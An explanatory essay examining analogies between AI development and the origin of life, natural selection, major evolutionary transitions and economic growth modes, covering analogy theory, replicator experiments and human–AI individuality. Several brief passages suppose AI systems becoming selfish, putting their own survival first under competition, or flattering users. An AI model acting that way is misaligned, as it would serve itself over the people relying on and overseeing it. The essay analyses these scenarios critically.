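# Comparing AI development with the origin of life, evolution and civilisation: what the analogies show and where they mislead

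## How arguments by analogy work, and how selection and training work

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) often reason about it by comparing it with older changes in the history of life and society, such as the appearance of the first molecules that copied themselves, the evolution of humans, the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. The habit is nearly as old as the theory of evolution. In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted in "Darwin Among the Machines" that machines would one day dominate the world. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich recount Butler's prediction in *The Selfish Machine?* and observe that many early forecasts like it relied on an outdated picture of evolution as a climb towards ever greater perfection, with machines as the next step.

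Nobody has yet seen what happens when machines surpass people in every kind of thinking, so researchers draw analogies with past cases. They can reach different conclusions from the same biology. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that machines have no reason to want dominance, because natural selection did not produce them. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and make them selfish. To judge between these arguments, a reader needs to know what makes an argument by analogy good or bad, what natural selection requires, and what developers do when they train a model.

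### The parts of an argument by analogy

In *Analogy*, the psychologist Gentner (2025) defines two cases as analogous when their parts are related to one another in the same way, even if the parts themselves look nothing alike. An argument by analogy uses such a similarity to reach a new conclusion. Philosophers call the familiar case the source and the less familiar case the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the form of the argument: the source resembles the target in certain known respects; the source has some further feature; therefore the target plausibly has that feature too, or one like it.

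The economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts of an analogy in 1921, and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse developed them in the 1960s. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between the source and the target, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target may or may not share, as far as anyone knows. The conclusion always comes from the neutral analogy, because nobody needs an analogy to establish what they already know. *The Technology of Analogical Models* (2022), a study of the economist Irving Fisher, says that Hesse gave the neutral properties the creative role in science.

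Hesse also set the two cases side by side in a table, with one column for each. Horizontal relations are the similarities between an item in one column and its counterpart in the other. Vertical relations link one feature of the source to another within its column, for instance as cause and effect.

Counting horizontal likenesses is not a reliable way to judge an analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out in 1964 that "has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of one colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so. An extra likeness can even weaken the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago and so resembles Antarctica more closely, but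 cold hinders life, so the warmer ancient planet is the better candidate.

Hesse therefore looked to the vertical relations. Her causal condition requires that, in the source, the known similarities bear causally on the feature that the argument projects, and that no compelling reason exists to deny the same kind of causal relation in the target. Paul Bartha, in 2010, put the test as two conditions:

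- **Prior association.** In the source, there must be a clear connection between the known similarities and the projected feature.
- **Potential for generalisation.** There must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would break it.

Bartha's version is more permissive because the connection can be a cause, a mathematical proof or a strong correlation. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning as it attracted the fluid. Hesse's condition would have ruled out this argument, because Franklin knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal. His prediction was nevertheless correct, though he called for an experiment rather than relying on the list. In comparisons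 between AI and evolution the connection is nearly always causal, so applying either test is much the same. We need to find out what produced the feature in the source and whether that cause is also at work in the target.

Even a good argument by analogy may establish very little. Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals and plants made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", and that the case for it rested on the many facts it explained. Analogies can also mislead researchers. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as if they were tuning forks and looked for the frequency patterns of a vibrating object in the light that atoms emit. Quantum theory later explained the frequencies of that light in an entirely different way.

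### Reid's inhabited planets

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made an argument by analogy that became a standard textbook example. He compared the Earth with Saturn, Jupiter, Mars, Venus and Mercury. All six planets orbit the Sun, get their light from it and are subject to the same law of gravitation. Some of the others were known to rotate, and so must have day and night, and some have moons. From these similarities Reid concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that the other planets might also have living inhabitants.

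The list is long and every item on it is true, but most of the items have no known connection to life. Sunlight is relevant because it feeds most living things on Earth. Nobody has shown that having a moon or obeying the law of gravitation makes a planet habitable. The Earth's Moon receives the same sunlight, turns on its axis and obeys the same gravity, yet it is barren. In Bartha's terms, the prior association is mostly missing. The potential for generalisation fails as well because, as astronomers later learned, Mercury has almost no atmosphere, the surface of Venus is hot enough to melt lead, and Jupiter and Saturn have no solid ground. The comparison also leaves out liquid water, on which all known life depends.

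Later philosophers disagreed about how much the argument was worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about the properties that might matter, while Susan Stebbing found it "suggestive" because its conclusion was so weak. These views are compatible, since the argument gave Reid a fair reason to keep studying the planets but little reason to expect life there. Finding microbes on Mars would not make the argument any better, because the planet's moons and orbit would not be the reason they were there.

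Reid was wary of this kind of reasoning. He thought it worked well in medicine, where a physician infers from one patient to the next, because human bodies are so alike that the same cause usually has the same effect. But he noted that ancient anatomists, who seldom dissected people, made many mistakes about human anatomy because they relied on dissecting the four-legged animals they thought were closest to humans. Reid warned that people tend to think things are more alike than they are, and that nobody should rely on an analogy when more direct evidence is available.

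### Natural selection

Most of the comparisons with AI use natural selection as all or part of their source. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, and *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. The members of a population differ from one another (variation). Those differences affect how well they survive and how much they reproduce (differential fitness). Offspring tend to resemble their parents in survival and reproduction (heredity). As long as all three principles hold, the population will change.

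A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose there are 1,000 aphids, insects that can reproduce without mating. A hundred are dark, which hides them from predators, and the rest are pale. Each dark aphid leaves three surviving offspring, and each pale one leaves two. The offspring have their parent's colour, and the parents die after reproducing.

| Generation | Dark | Pale | Share that is dark |
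|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 1 | 300 | 1,800 | 14% |
| 2 | 900 | 3,600 | 20% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 7,200 | 27% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 14,400 | 36% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 28,800 | 46% |
| 6 | 72,900 | 57,600 | 56% |

In each generation the ratio of dark to pale aphids grows by a factor of 3/2. If *p* is the dark share now, the share in the next generation is 3*p* / (3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)). The spread stops if any one condition is missing. If all the aphids are pale, there is no dark colour to spread. If aphids of both colours leave two offspring each, the dark share stays at 10 per cent, apart from chance. If colour is not inherited, and a tenth of every brood is dark whatever the parent's colour, the share also stays at 10 per cent, even though dark aphids still survive better.

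The pale aphids in the table are multiplying too. Natural selection does not require competition for scarce resources. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population still rises. The calculation also involves no purpose or foresight. The dark form spreads because it leaves more offspring than the pale form.

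Selection does not need living things. Lewontin describes experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed an enzyme that copies RNA (a molecule that, like DNA, carries genetic information) with the ingredients for making more of it. Copying errors produced mutant molecules, some of which copied faster than the original. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0 minutes. At those rates, a mutant that began as one molecule in a thousand would make up half the mixture after about 39 minutes, as long as the ingredients lasted. Without the chemical, both kinds doubled every minute, so the mutant's greater fitness depended on its surroundings as well as on its own properties.

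Lewontin's principles don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so both genes and culture can satisfy them. People can therefore ask whether AI systems evolve, but the principles' generality doesn't answer that question. *Evolution and Natural Selection* says Lewontin's 1985 restatement of the conditions is best read as a conditional statement, meaning that evolution follows if a population meets them. Finding out whether a given population does meet them requires studying that population.

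### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by repeatedly adding a likely token to the text and running again. Its output depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has many billions of them. Developers start them at random values, so the program produces gibberish at first.

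Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next in the text. If the next token was "mat", a model that gave it a probability of 0.25 has a loss of about 1.39 on that token, and a model that gave it 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69.

Training reduces the loss by gradient descent. For every parameter, the training software calculates how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small distance in the direction that most reduces the loss, and repeats this with new text. The new parameters are θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the old parameters, ∇L(θ) is the slopes of the loss, and η sets the size of the step. For example, a model might have a single parameter *w* and a loss of (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 0, the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. If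 η is 0.1, the first step takes *w* to 0.6 and the loss to 5.76, and the second takes *w* to 1.08 and the loss to about 3.69. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

As ordinarily described, training a neural network by gradient descent differs from natural selection. Training changes one network step by step, without offspring or rivals. The slope of the error determines the direction of each change, whereas mutations arise without regard to whether they will help. Under certain assumptions, however, mathematicians can write the two processes in similar forms.

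Most of the training text is used in pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of human writing. The pretrained model continues any text it receives in a way that fits. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or carries out tasks of many steps, and the results are scored by human raters, by a second model trained to imitate their ratings, or by an automatic check such as whether a piece of code runs. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This resembles selection more than pretraining does, because the outputs vary and some do better than others. However, the outputs do not reproduce, and their lasting effect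 is a change in the parameters of a single network.

Developers save versions of the model during training, test them, drop some and release others. After release, customers decide which models to use, and the owner runs enough copies to meet demand. To make the next model, a developer may continue training an old one, or start again from random parameters but keep the data and methods that worked. The developer may also train the new model on text written by the old one. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, outsiders can make and spread their own variants.

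### Two places where something like selection could act

"Selection" can refer to what happens at either of two points in this sequence. Many disputes about AI and evolution go wrong because each side means a different one.

Training selects among possible settings of a network's parameters, or among the habits and internal mechanisms those settings produce. The loss or reward determines which are kept. Developers write this criterion, but they may not foresee everything that satisfies it. "Selection" is a loose word here, because the standard method doesn't involve a population of networks that reproduce.

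Finished AI systems form a population in a more literal sense. Models differ, some attract more users than others, and features of the successful ones reappear in their successors through copied parameters or borrowed data and methods. Selection depends on developers' judgement, customers' choices, cost and regulation, and no single person sets the criterion. People make choices throughout this process, which is the main reason Boudry and Friederich doubt that it will have the effects that blind selection had on animals.

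Selection in biology also acts at more than one level, and the levels can favour different things. Lewontin describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal hereditary particle multiplies faster than the normal one inside the cell. Fungi that carry only the abnormal particle die, so selection among whole organisms favours the normal form. Something similar could happen with AI if raters reward flattering answers during training and customers later abandon the model because it flatters them. If customers like the flattery, both pressures will favour it.

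So evidence about training seldom settles a claim about selection, or vice versa. Showing that gradient descent involves no population doesn't refute the claim that competition between companies will favour ruthless systems. Likewise, we could know that customers prefer obedient assistants without knowing what goals, if any, training gave those assistants.

The table lists the main comparisons people make, with the source, the part of AI development they apply it to, and the conclusion they draw.

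| Source | Target | What people infer about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The first self-copying molecules, and later major transitions in evolution | AI systems that people or programs can copy and modify | AI may begin a new kind of evolution, or join with humans in a new kind of individual |
| The rise of farming and industry | The economic effects of AI | Growth may speed up as sharply as it did then |
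| Natural selection as a process | Gradient descent, within training | What biologists know about selection may carry over to training |
| Human desires that no longer serve reproduction | The goals that form within training | A trained system may pursue something other than what its developers intended |
| The rapid rise of humans over other animals | The growth of AI abilities | Abilities may jump suddenly, and good behaviour may not keep up |
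| Competition among organisms | Competition among finished AI systems | The systems that spread may be the ones that put their own survival first |

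## AI compared with the origin of life and later evolutionary transitions

### Butler and the ladder of progress

In June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's "Darwin Among the Machines". Butler traced the machinery of his day back to the lever, the wedge and the pulley, much as a naturalist traces animals back to simpler ancestors. He wrote that pocket watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. People were also giving machines increasing power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He expected machines to rule eventually and to keep humans roughly as humans keep horses and dogs.

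Butler had good evidence that machines were improving, but his conclusion that they would rule over people also depended on the old picture of evolution as a ladder, on which higher forms govern lower ones. Natural selection doesn't rank organisms this way, and the form that spreads may be simpler than the one it replaces. Tapeworms have no gut, although their ancestors had one. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) finds traces of the ladder even in modern writing on the odds of intelligent life. For example, the physicist Brandon Carter wrote of a "stage of advancement", although he rejected the idea that evolution leads up to humans.

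Butler still has an argument without the ladder. People choose which machines to build and buy, and they mostly choose the more capable ones, so machines will keep getting more capable as long as people keep choosing this way. That by itself is no reason to expect machines to take charge. Butler also answered the objection that machines cannot reproduce. He wrote in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system.

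### The first replicator as a precedent

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson over whether AI might suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson preferred to compare AI with the arrival of farming and industry. In his essay "The First World Takeover", Yudkowsky looked for a precedent in the origin of life, a comparison that doesn't depend on a ladder of stages.

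1. Before life began, nothing in the universe accumulated good designs. Some stars burned longer than others, but they did not pass on whatever made them last, so each new star started from scratch.
2. The first replicator changed this. Some of its copies contained errors, a few of the errors improved copying, and the improved copies went on to produce further variants.
3. Nobody watching the earlier universe could have predicted the result by extending its trends. That would have taken a detailed causal model of what replication can do.
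4. An AI that improves its own design would again change how new designs come about.
5. We should therefore expect another break with past trends, as sharp as the first.

The essay argues only for the first three steps. The other two come from the wider debate, though at least one reader immediately guessed that the essay would lead to them.

Yudkowsky measures how special a design is in bits. A blind search would hit a 40-bit design about once in 2⁴⁰ (roughly a trillion) tries. If the design consists of 40 yes-or-no choices and the searcher can keep each correct choice as soon as it turns up, each takes two tries on average, so the whole design takes about 80. The search is this short only if each correct choice brings some advantage by itself, because otherwise the searcher can't tell which ones to keep.

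In Yudkowsky's account, the number of copies matters much less than the search for better designs. If the first replicator had one chance in 10³⁰ of forming, and then made 10¹⁰ copies, an observer looking at random would be 10¹⁰ times likelier to find one. But copying errors also produced slightly different designs, some of them better. He imagines someone replacing several tonnes of primitive replicators with a few modern cells. This would advance evolution by billions of years, even though it would reduce the mass of living matter.

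The first step of the argument is too simple. Yudkowsky's readers raised a weak objection to it. They pointed out that lifeless processes also find good solutions, as when water finds a short way to the sea or a crack follows the weakest path through a material, but no crack improves on the cracks before it. There is a stronger objection from research on the origin of life. Koonin (2026), in *The first major transition*, reconstructs the origin of life as a union of compartments and replicating molecules. The compartments, perhaps small bubbles of fatty membrane, enclosed chemical reactions that sustained one another, and they grew and split without any genes. The replicating molecules came later and may have begun as parasites inside the compartments. Weak selection was already acting before they arrived, because more stable compartments lasted longer. Koonin doubts that anyone can fix an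 objective moment at which life began. If he is right, no single replicator changed everything, and cumulative search arrived in stages.

Life on Earth is also a single case, and people easily infer too much from it. Everything now alive has a common ancestor, but that doesn't show how rarely replicators form, or whether the surviving line was the first, the best or the luckiest. Yudkowsky thinks replicators form very rarely, since otherwise the stars should be full of life. But Mills and colleagues report that most people who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky. Mills and colleagues also cite an estimate by Raup and Valentine that life could have begun at least ten times, with one line surviving. Established life may have outcompeted any later beginnings, and it destroyed the conditions in which it had first formed by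 filling the air with oxygen. Common ancestry is therefore not evidence that the first AI to improve itself would win outright.

More than three billion years passed between the first replicators and the first people. Mills and colleagues examine five events that writers often propose as improbable steps on the way to humans: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. On average, 0.84 billion years separate each event from the next. Carter explained such delays by proposing that one or more of the steps were extremely unlikely. Mills and colleagues suggest instead that the early Earth was unfit for complex cells and animals, which could not appear until the environment changed.

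Yudkowsky can answer that early evolution was a very poor search process, with neither sex nor accurate copying, and that AI would be a far better one. But then the reason to expect speed is what we believe about AI, and the origin of life adds no support. If the environment caused the delay, a lack of oxygen would have held up a better search too. An AI designing its successor may also have to wait for chips, electricity and experimental results. One of the essay's readers raised the related doubt that evolution tests every design against the world, whereas a mind tests its designs against a model of the world that may be wrong.

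The most damaging objection also came from a reader. If, as Yudkowsky says, no surface analogy could have foreseen the first replicator, it is unclear why an analogy with it should help us foresee what AI will do. The reader reasoned that the origin of life can teach us only about upheavals that existing models fail to predict. Hanson's models already predicted an upheaval, caused by software copies of human brains. People have also been debating such an event for decades, so it is not unforeseen in the way the lesson requires. Yudkowsky's more modest point still holds: a new process can break old trends, so a long record of steady trends cannot rule out a break. To learn whether self-improving AI would be such a process, we need the causal modelling he recommended.

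### Self-copying programs in a soup of random code

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, thinks that life arises readily and that later evolution and technology continue in the same way, whereas Yudkowsky treats the origin of life as a fluke that broke sharply with the past. Agüera y Arcas's evidence comes from experiments with very short computer programs.

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how Thomas Ray wrote a self-copying program by hand and released it inside Tierra, a simulated computer, where some of its mutated descendants became parasites. John Koza found other self-copying programs by generating programs at random. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues later wanted to know whether self-copiers would appear without anyone designing or rewarding them, the question they took up in *Computational Life* (2024).

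Their "soup" held 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. They wrote the programs in a language adapted from Brainfuck, which is deliberately minimal. Ten of the 256 possible values of a byte are commands, such as copying a byte, moving along by one, or jumping back to the start of a loop. Most of the other values do nothing. In each round, or epoch, the software paired programs at random, joined each pair into a string of 128 bytes and ran it. Because commands and data share the same string, a program could overwrite itself or its partner. The software then cut the string in half and returned both halves to the soup. It also changed a small proportion of bytes at random. It did not score the programs, and it never added or removed any.

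For a long time very little happens. Then, in many runs, a program appears with a short loop that copies it, one byte at a time, over the contents of its partner's half. There are now two copies of the program, and soon there are thousands. In one run that the researchers traced byte by byte, the first copier appeared after about 2,350 epochs, and a different family of copiers later took over the soup.

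Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers by compressing the soup like a computer file. They took the Shannon entropy of the individual bytes, a measure of how varied they are, and subtracted the compressed size per byte. For random bytes both numbers are about 8 bits, so the difference is close to zero. A soup full of copies still contains varied bytes but compresses well, so the difference rises, and they looked for soups in which it reached 1. They ran each of four versions 1,000 times.

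| Version of the experiment | Share of runs with a takeover |
|---|---|
| Random start, 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| Random start plus one hand-written copier, 128 epochs | 22% |
| Random start, 16,000 epochs | 40% |
| Random start, 16,000 epochs, no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings | About 50% |

The researchers used the short runs to test whether copiers were present from the beginning. A single copier takes over only about a fifth of the time, so even if every takeover in the short runs came from a copier in the starting soup, only one or two soups in a hundred began with one. Copiers also arose in the runs without mutation, so random changes are not necessary. The researchers concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

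Agüera y Arcas later co-wrote a paper that undermines that conclusion, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a test that recognises an individual self-copier, so they no longer had to wait for copiers to take over the soup. In the ordinary soup, the first copier appeared after an average of 5 million programs. Generating programs uniformly at random took 29 million. But random generation took only 450,000 when the researchers drew half of the bytes from the commands, and 94,000 when they added one more useful value to the commands. With the same favourable mix of bytes, small random mutations at the lowest rate they tried also produced a copier sooner than the soup did, after 1.9 million programs.

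The researchers chose that mix knowing what a copier needs, which made copiers somewhat easier to find at random. With mutations drawn evenly from all 256 values, the search took at least 200 million programs. Even so, Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to find copiers. They also tested the role of mergers, in which the soup copies certain bytes together for the first time. When they limited how far mergers could build on earlier mergers, copiers still appeared but did not take over. Interaction seems to matter more for the spread of copiers than for their origin.

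Whether self-copying programs emerge and take over depends greatly on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one command, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no copiers after billions of executions, although a hand-written copier often took over when they added one. The shortest copier they could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a modified version. Copiers of that length may be too unlikely to form by chance.

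### From the soup to AI

In *Origins*, the opening chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas builds a much larger thesis on these results. He writes that life seems to arise wherever an environment supports computation and offers some randomness and enough time. He explains the growth of complexity by symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms merge to form a new kind. The biologist Lynn Margulis championed this idea in the 1960s, arguing that mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, descend from free-living bacteria that another cell engulfed. Agüera y Arcas thinks mergers produce the major increases in complexity, while mutation and selection fine-tune what already exists. He thinks technology advances in a similar way. A spear, for example, joins a stone point, a shaft and a binding, and makes possible designs that nobody could reach by improving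 the point alone. He regards AI as the latest of these mergers, between people and their machines.

On this view, we should expect AI to combine with what already exists more than replace it. Bacteria continued to flourish after complex cells appeared, and people kept making stone knives after they had spears.

The evidence gets weaker at each step. No copiers arose in SUBLEQ, although it had computation, randomness and a good deal of time. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say they have no general theory of which languages will produce copiers. The retest also weakened the link between the soup and symbiogenesis, because copiers can appear without elaborate mergers. Knierim and colleagues also do not consider the pairing of programs a good model of how organisms exchange genes. The case for symbiogenesis in biology is unaffected, because it rests on the study of real cells. But the word "merger"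 covers very different things. Mitochondria cannot live outside the cell, and the cell's descendants inherit them when it divides. A spear's shaft does not reproduce, and a person who uses a chatbot looks more like someone holding a spear than like a cell with mitochondria.

Trained models also differ greatly from the soup. Programs in the soup rewrite each other whenever they run, whereas running a language model neither changes its parameters nor copies it. Developers set those parameters by reducing a measured error, and the soup has no such measure. A self-copier in the soup needs only a handful of commands, while copying a large model means moving many billions of numbers to another machine that can run them. The experiments therefore give no reason to expect a self-copier to form by accident inside a trained model.

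They may be more informative about settings in which AI systems can change one another's instructions, such as a group of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that share a store of notes and code. A piece of text in that store that happened to cause its own copying could spread without anyone choosing it, and it would not need a goal. The Antikythera chapter calls the copiers' code "purposive", but only in the sense that an observer can work out what each part does and a mutation can break it. The copiers became common because they made copies, and nothing in them represents an aim.

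### What counts as a major transition

To judge whether people and AI could merge as cells and mitochondria did, we need to know what biologists mean by a major transition in evolution. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the term in 1995, mainly for changes in how living things store and transmit information. The last of the eight transitions on their list was from primate societies to human societies with language. They also noticed that things that could replicate independently before a transition could often replicate only as parts of a larger whole after it.

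Later biologists turned this observation into a narrower definition. Mills and colleagues explain that a major transition in the narrow sense is the emergence of a new population of evolutionary individuals. A unit is an evolutionary individual if Lewontin's three principles apply to the whole unit, not only to its parts. An animal qualifies because its cells reproduce together as one body. Human language is a transition only in the broad sense, because people who speak to each other still reproduce separately.

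AI can reasonably be called a major transition in the broad sense, since it changes how people store and pass on information, and some researchers make the same claim for AI systems that could evolve by themselves. But the label tells us very little about what will follow, and it doesn't put AI on a path towards higher intelligence. Mills and colleagues point out that the narrow definition covers naked mole-rat colonies and the Portuguese man o' war, a floating colony of specialised animals, neither of which has anything to do with the origin of humans. It leaves out the photosynthesis that gave us oxygen to breathe and the origin of our own species. They call it a category error to treat the list of transitions as a list of steps towards human intelligence. Presenting AI as the next item on such a list is a return to Butler's ladder.

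The narrow sense is harder to meet. Biologists divide these transitions into fraternal ones, in which relatives join, as cells did in the first animals, and egalitarian ones, in which unrelated partners join, as in the first complex cells. A transition involving humans and AI would usually count as egalitarian. Despite the name, the partners need not end up equal, but their reproduction must be aligned. Koonin describes a simulation that illustrates why.

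In the simulation, primitive cells that contain replicating molecules compete with cells that contain none. Some replicators help their cell divide and others are parasites, but all use up the cell's resources. If replicators can copy themselves many times between cell divisions, the fastest copiers multiply, parasites spread, and the cells run out of resources and die, so the cells without replicators take over. The result reverses if the replicators copy themselves once per division. Each division shares them out at random, so some cells receive only helpful ones, and the descendants of those cells take over.

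Software easily breaks that condition, because a company can copy an AI system thousands of times in the years it takes one child to grow up. If how often a system gets copied depends on something other than the welfare of a particular human partner, selection among the copies will be much faster than selection among human–AI pairs.

### Whether humans and AI could form one individual

Researchers have already proposed that humans have undergone, or will undergo, an evolutionary transition of their own. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, describes one such proposal by Andersson and Czárán. They hold that closed groups of humans, together with their distinctive culture, began to act as higher-level organisms more than half a million years ago. According to the introduction, guesses about a higher-level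 organism that does not exist or is only beginning to emerge are hard to assess.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) argued that humans and AI could soon undergo an evolutionary transition together, because social customs can supply the inheritance that biology does not. Children already resemble their parents, so someone would only need to transfer algorithms from the parents' AI devices to the children's.

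In September 2025 Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg took up the question again in the journal PNAS. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises their argument that humans shape AI, AI increasingly shapes what humans think and do, and this feedback might make AI "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual". To meet the narrow definition, humans and AI together would have to reproduce and pass on their joint organisation. Feedback alone is not enough, since people and books have shaped each other for centuries without forming new individuals.

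Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes how that might happen. He calls a transition autogenic when the new part comes from within a lineage, as AI comes from humans, and then becomes part of what parents pass on to offspring. Most things that lineages produce never lead to such a transition. Duplicated genes stay inside the organism, and tools and language change how people live without forming new individuals. Some products escape altogether, such as the facial tumour of Tasmanian devils, which began as the cells of one animal and now passes from devil to devil as an evolving lineage. In experiments with microbes, though, mutant cells that exploited a group have sometimes become its means of reproduction. Rainey describes three routes that humans and AI could take.

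| Route | Does the human–AI pair reproduce? | How would it pass on its organisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI systems that do not reproduce | No, only the humans do | It would not, although updates preserve improvements to the AI |
| AI lineages that reproduce and form partnerships with humans | Only if the two come to reproduce together | Each partner has its own inheritance, and something must keep the partners' descendants together |
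| AI that parents hand on to their children | Yes, if a stable rule governs the handing on | Children receive systems derived from their parents' systems |

Rainey thinks today's large language models broadly fit the first description. Developers retrain and update them, and improvements carry over, much as Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that animals inherit traits their parents acquired. Such systems could affect which people have more children. Rainey imagines institutions that allow people to reproduce only if they are paired with a particular AI system. Even this would only approach a transition, because the pair would still not reproduce as a unit.

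Butler would have disputed the claim that these models do not reproduce. If clover reproduces with the help of bees, a model whose parameters developers copy and modify might be said to reproduce with the help of developers. Rainey accepts that the boundary between evolution and design is blurred for artefacts, and that it is unclear what should count as their reproduction. But the answer makes no difference to the human–AI pair, because developers copy models without regard to when their users have children.

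The same problem affects partnerships with AI systems that reproduce by themselves. Rainey compares them with symbioses in nature, where partners with different interests need ways of punishing cheats or choosing whom to cooperate with. Koonin's simulation suggests that these methods may not be enough. AI systems that could copy themselves at any time would soon outnumber those that did so only when a child was born, unless something limited the copying.

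If parents handed AI on to their children, the copying would be tied to human births, which would avoid this difficulty. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. Parents already pass on devices, subscriptions and settings, though he classes this as cultural transmission. Heredity is the weak point, because developers replace their models within a few years at most. A child would probably use the same new model as everyone else and inherit at best some stored preferences and records, so differences between families would fade instead of accumulating.

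Selection among families would also be very slow. Suppose that one kind of human–AI pairing begins in a tenth of families and gives them 10 per cent more children than other families in each generation. The same calculation used for the aphids shows that the pairing would take 23 generations to reach half the population, or about 575 years at 25 years to a generation.

Rainey also discusses businesses, which could change much faster because their reproduction doesn't depend on human births. Firms vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system, someone could copy that system to a new site and hire new people to work with it. The new firm would resemble its parent, and market competition could favour the kinds of firm that produced the most faithful descendants. People would keep their jobs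 as long as they followed the AI's routines. However, restaurant chains already copy their routines through operating manuals, and they have not become organisms. Head office decides where to open the next branch, and staff can leave. The AI would have to take over those decisions, or at least make them much more uniform, before selection could act on the firm as a unit in the way Rainey describes.

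Even if a human–AI pair reproduced as a unit, it would not necessarily have a single mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) distinguishes whether such a pair is an evolutionary individual from what further organisation it would need to be a cognitive one.

Humans would not necessarily be in charge of a combined human–AI individual. When an archaeon, a single-celled organism superficially like a bacterium, joined with a bacterium to form the first complex cell, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. The first part of the warning has good support, because the parts lost independence in every known transition of this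 kind. But we cannot infer from the complex cell which partner would dominate in another case. The warning as a whole applies only once selection acts on humans and AI as a unit, which requires forms of reproduction and inheritance that no human–AI pair yet has. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) makes clear that Rainey is setting out conditions by which biologists could recognise such a change, not predicting that it will happen.

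## AI compared with the rise of farming, industry and civilisation

People who compare AI with the rise of civilisation may mean any of three things. Some mean the growth of the world economy, and ask whether AI will speed it up as farming and industry did. Others put many AI agents together and ask whether they form a society, with a division of labour, rules and shared beliefs. A few mean the tools a civilisation uses to store and pass on knowledge, such as writing and markets, and count AI as another of them. Evidence for one of these comparisons is rarely evidence for another. For example, a group of AI agents could develop rules and shared beliefs without adding anything to economic output.

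### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson worked out his comparison with farming and industry ten years before he debated Yudkowsky. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models two million years of world product, the total value of everything people produce. The May 2000 revision describes that history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate.

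Nobody measured the world's output in 5000 BC, so the economic historian Brad De Long estimated it from population. He reasoned that most people used to live close to subsistence, so more output mostly meant more people. Hanson used De Long's series but replaced the figures from before 10,000 BC. He used genetic evidence to estimate a population of about ten thousand in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. Three growth modes fit the resulting 54-point series with an average error of 1.7 per cent. Hanson also included an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains, which is not a form of economic output.

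| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144-fold |

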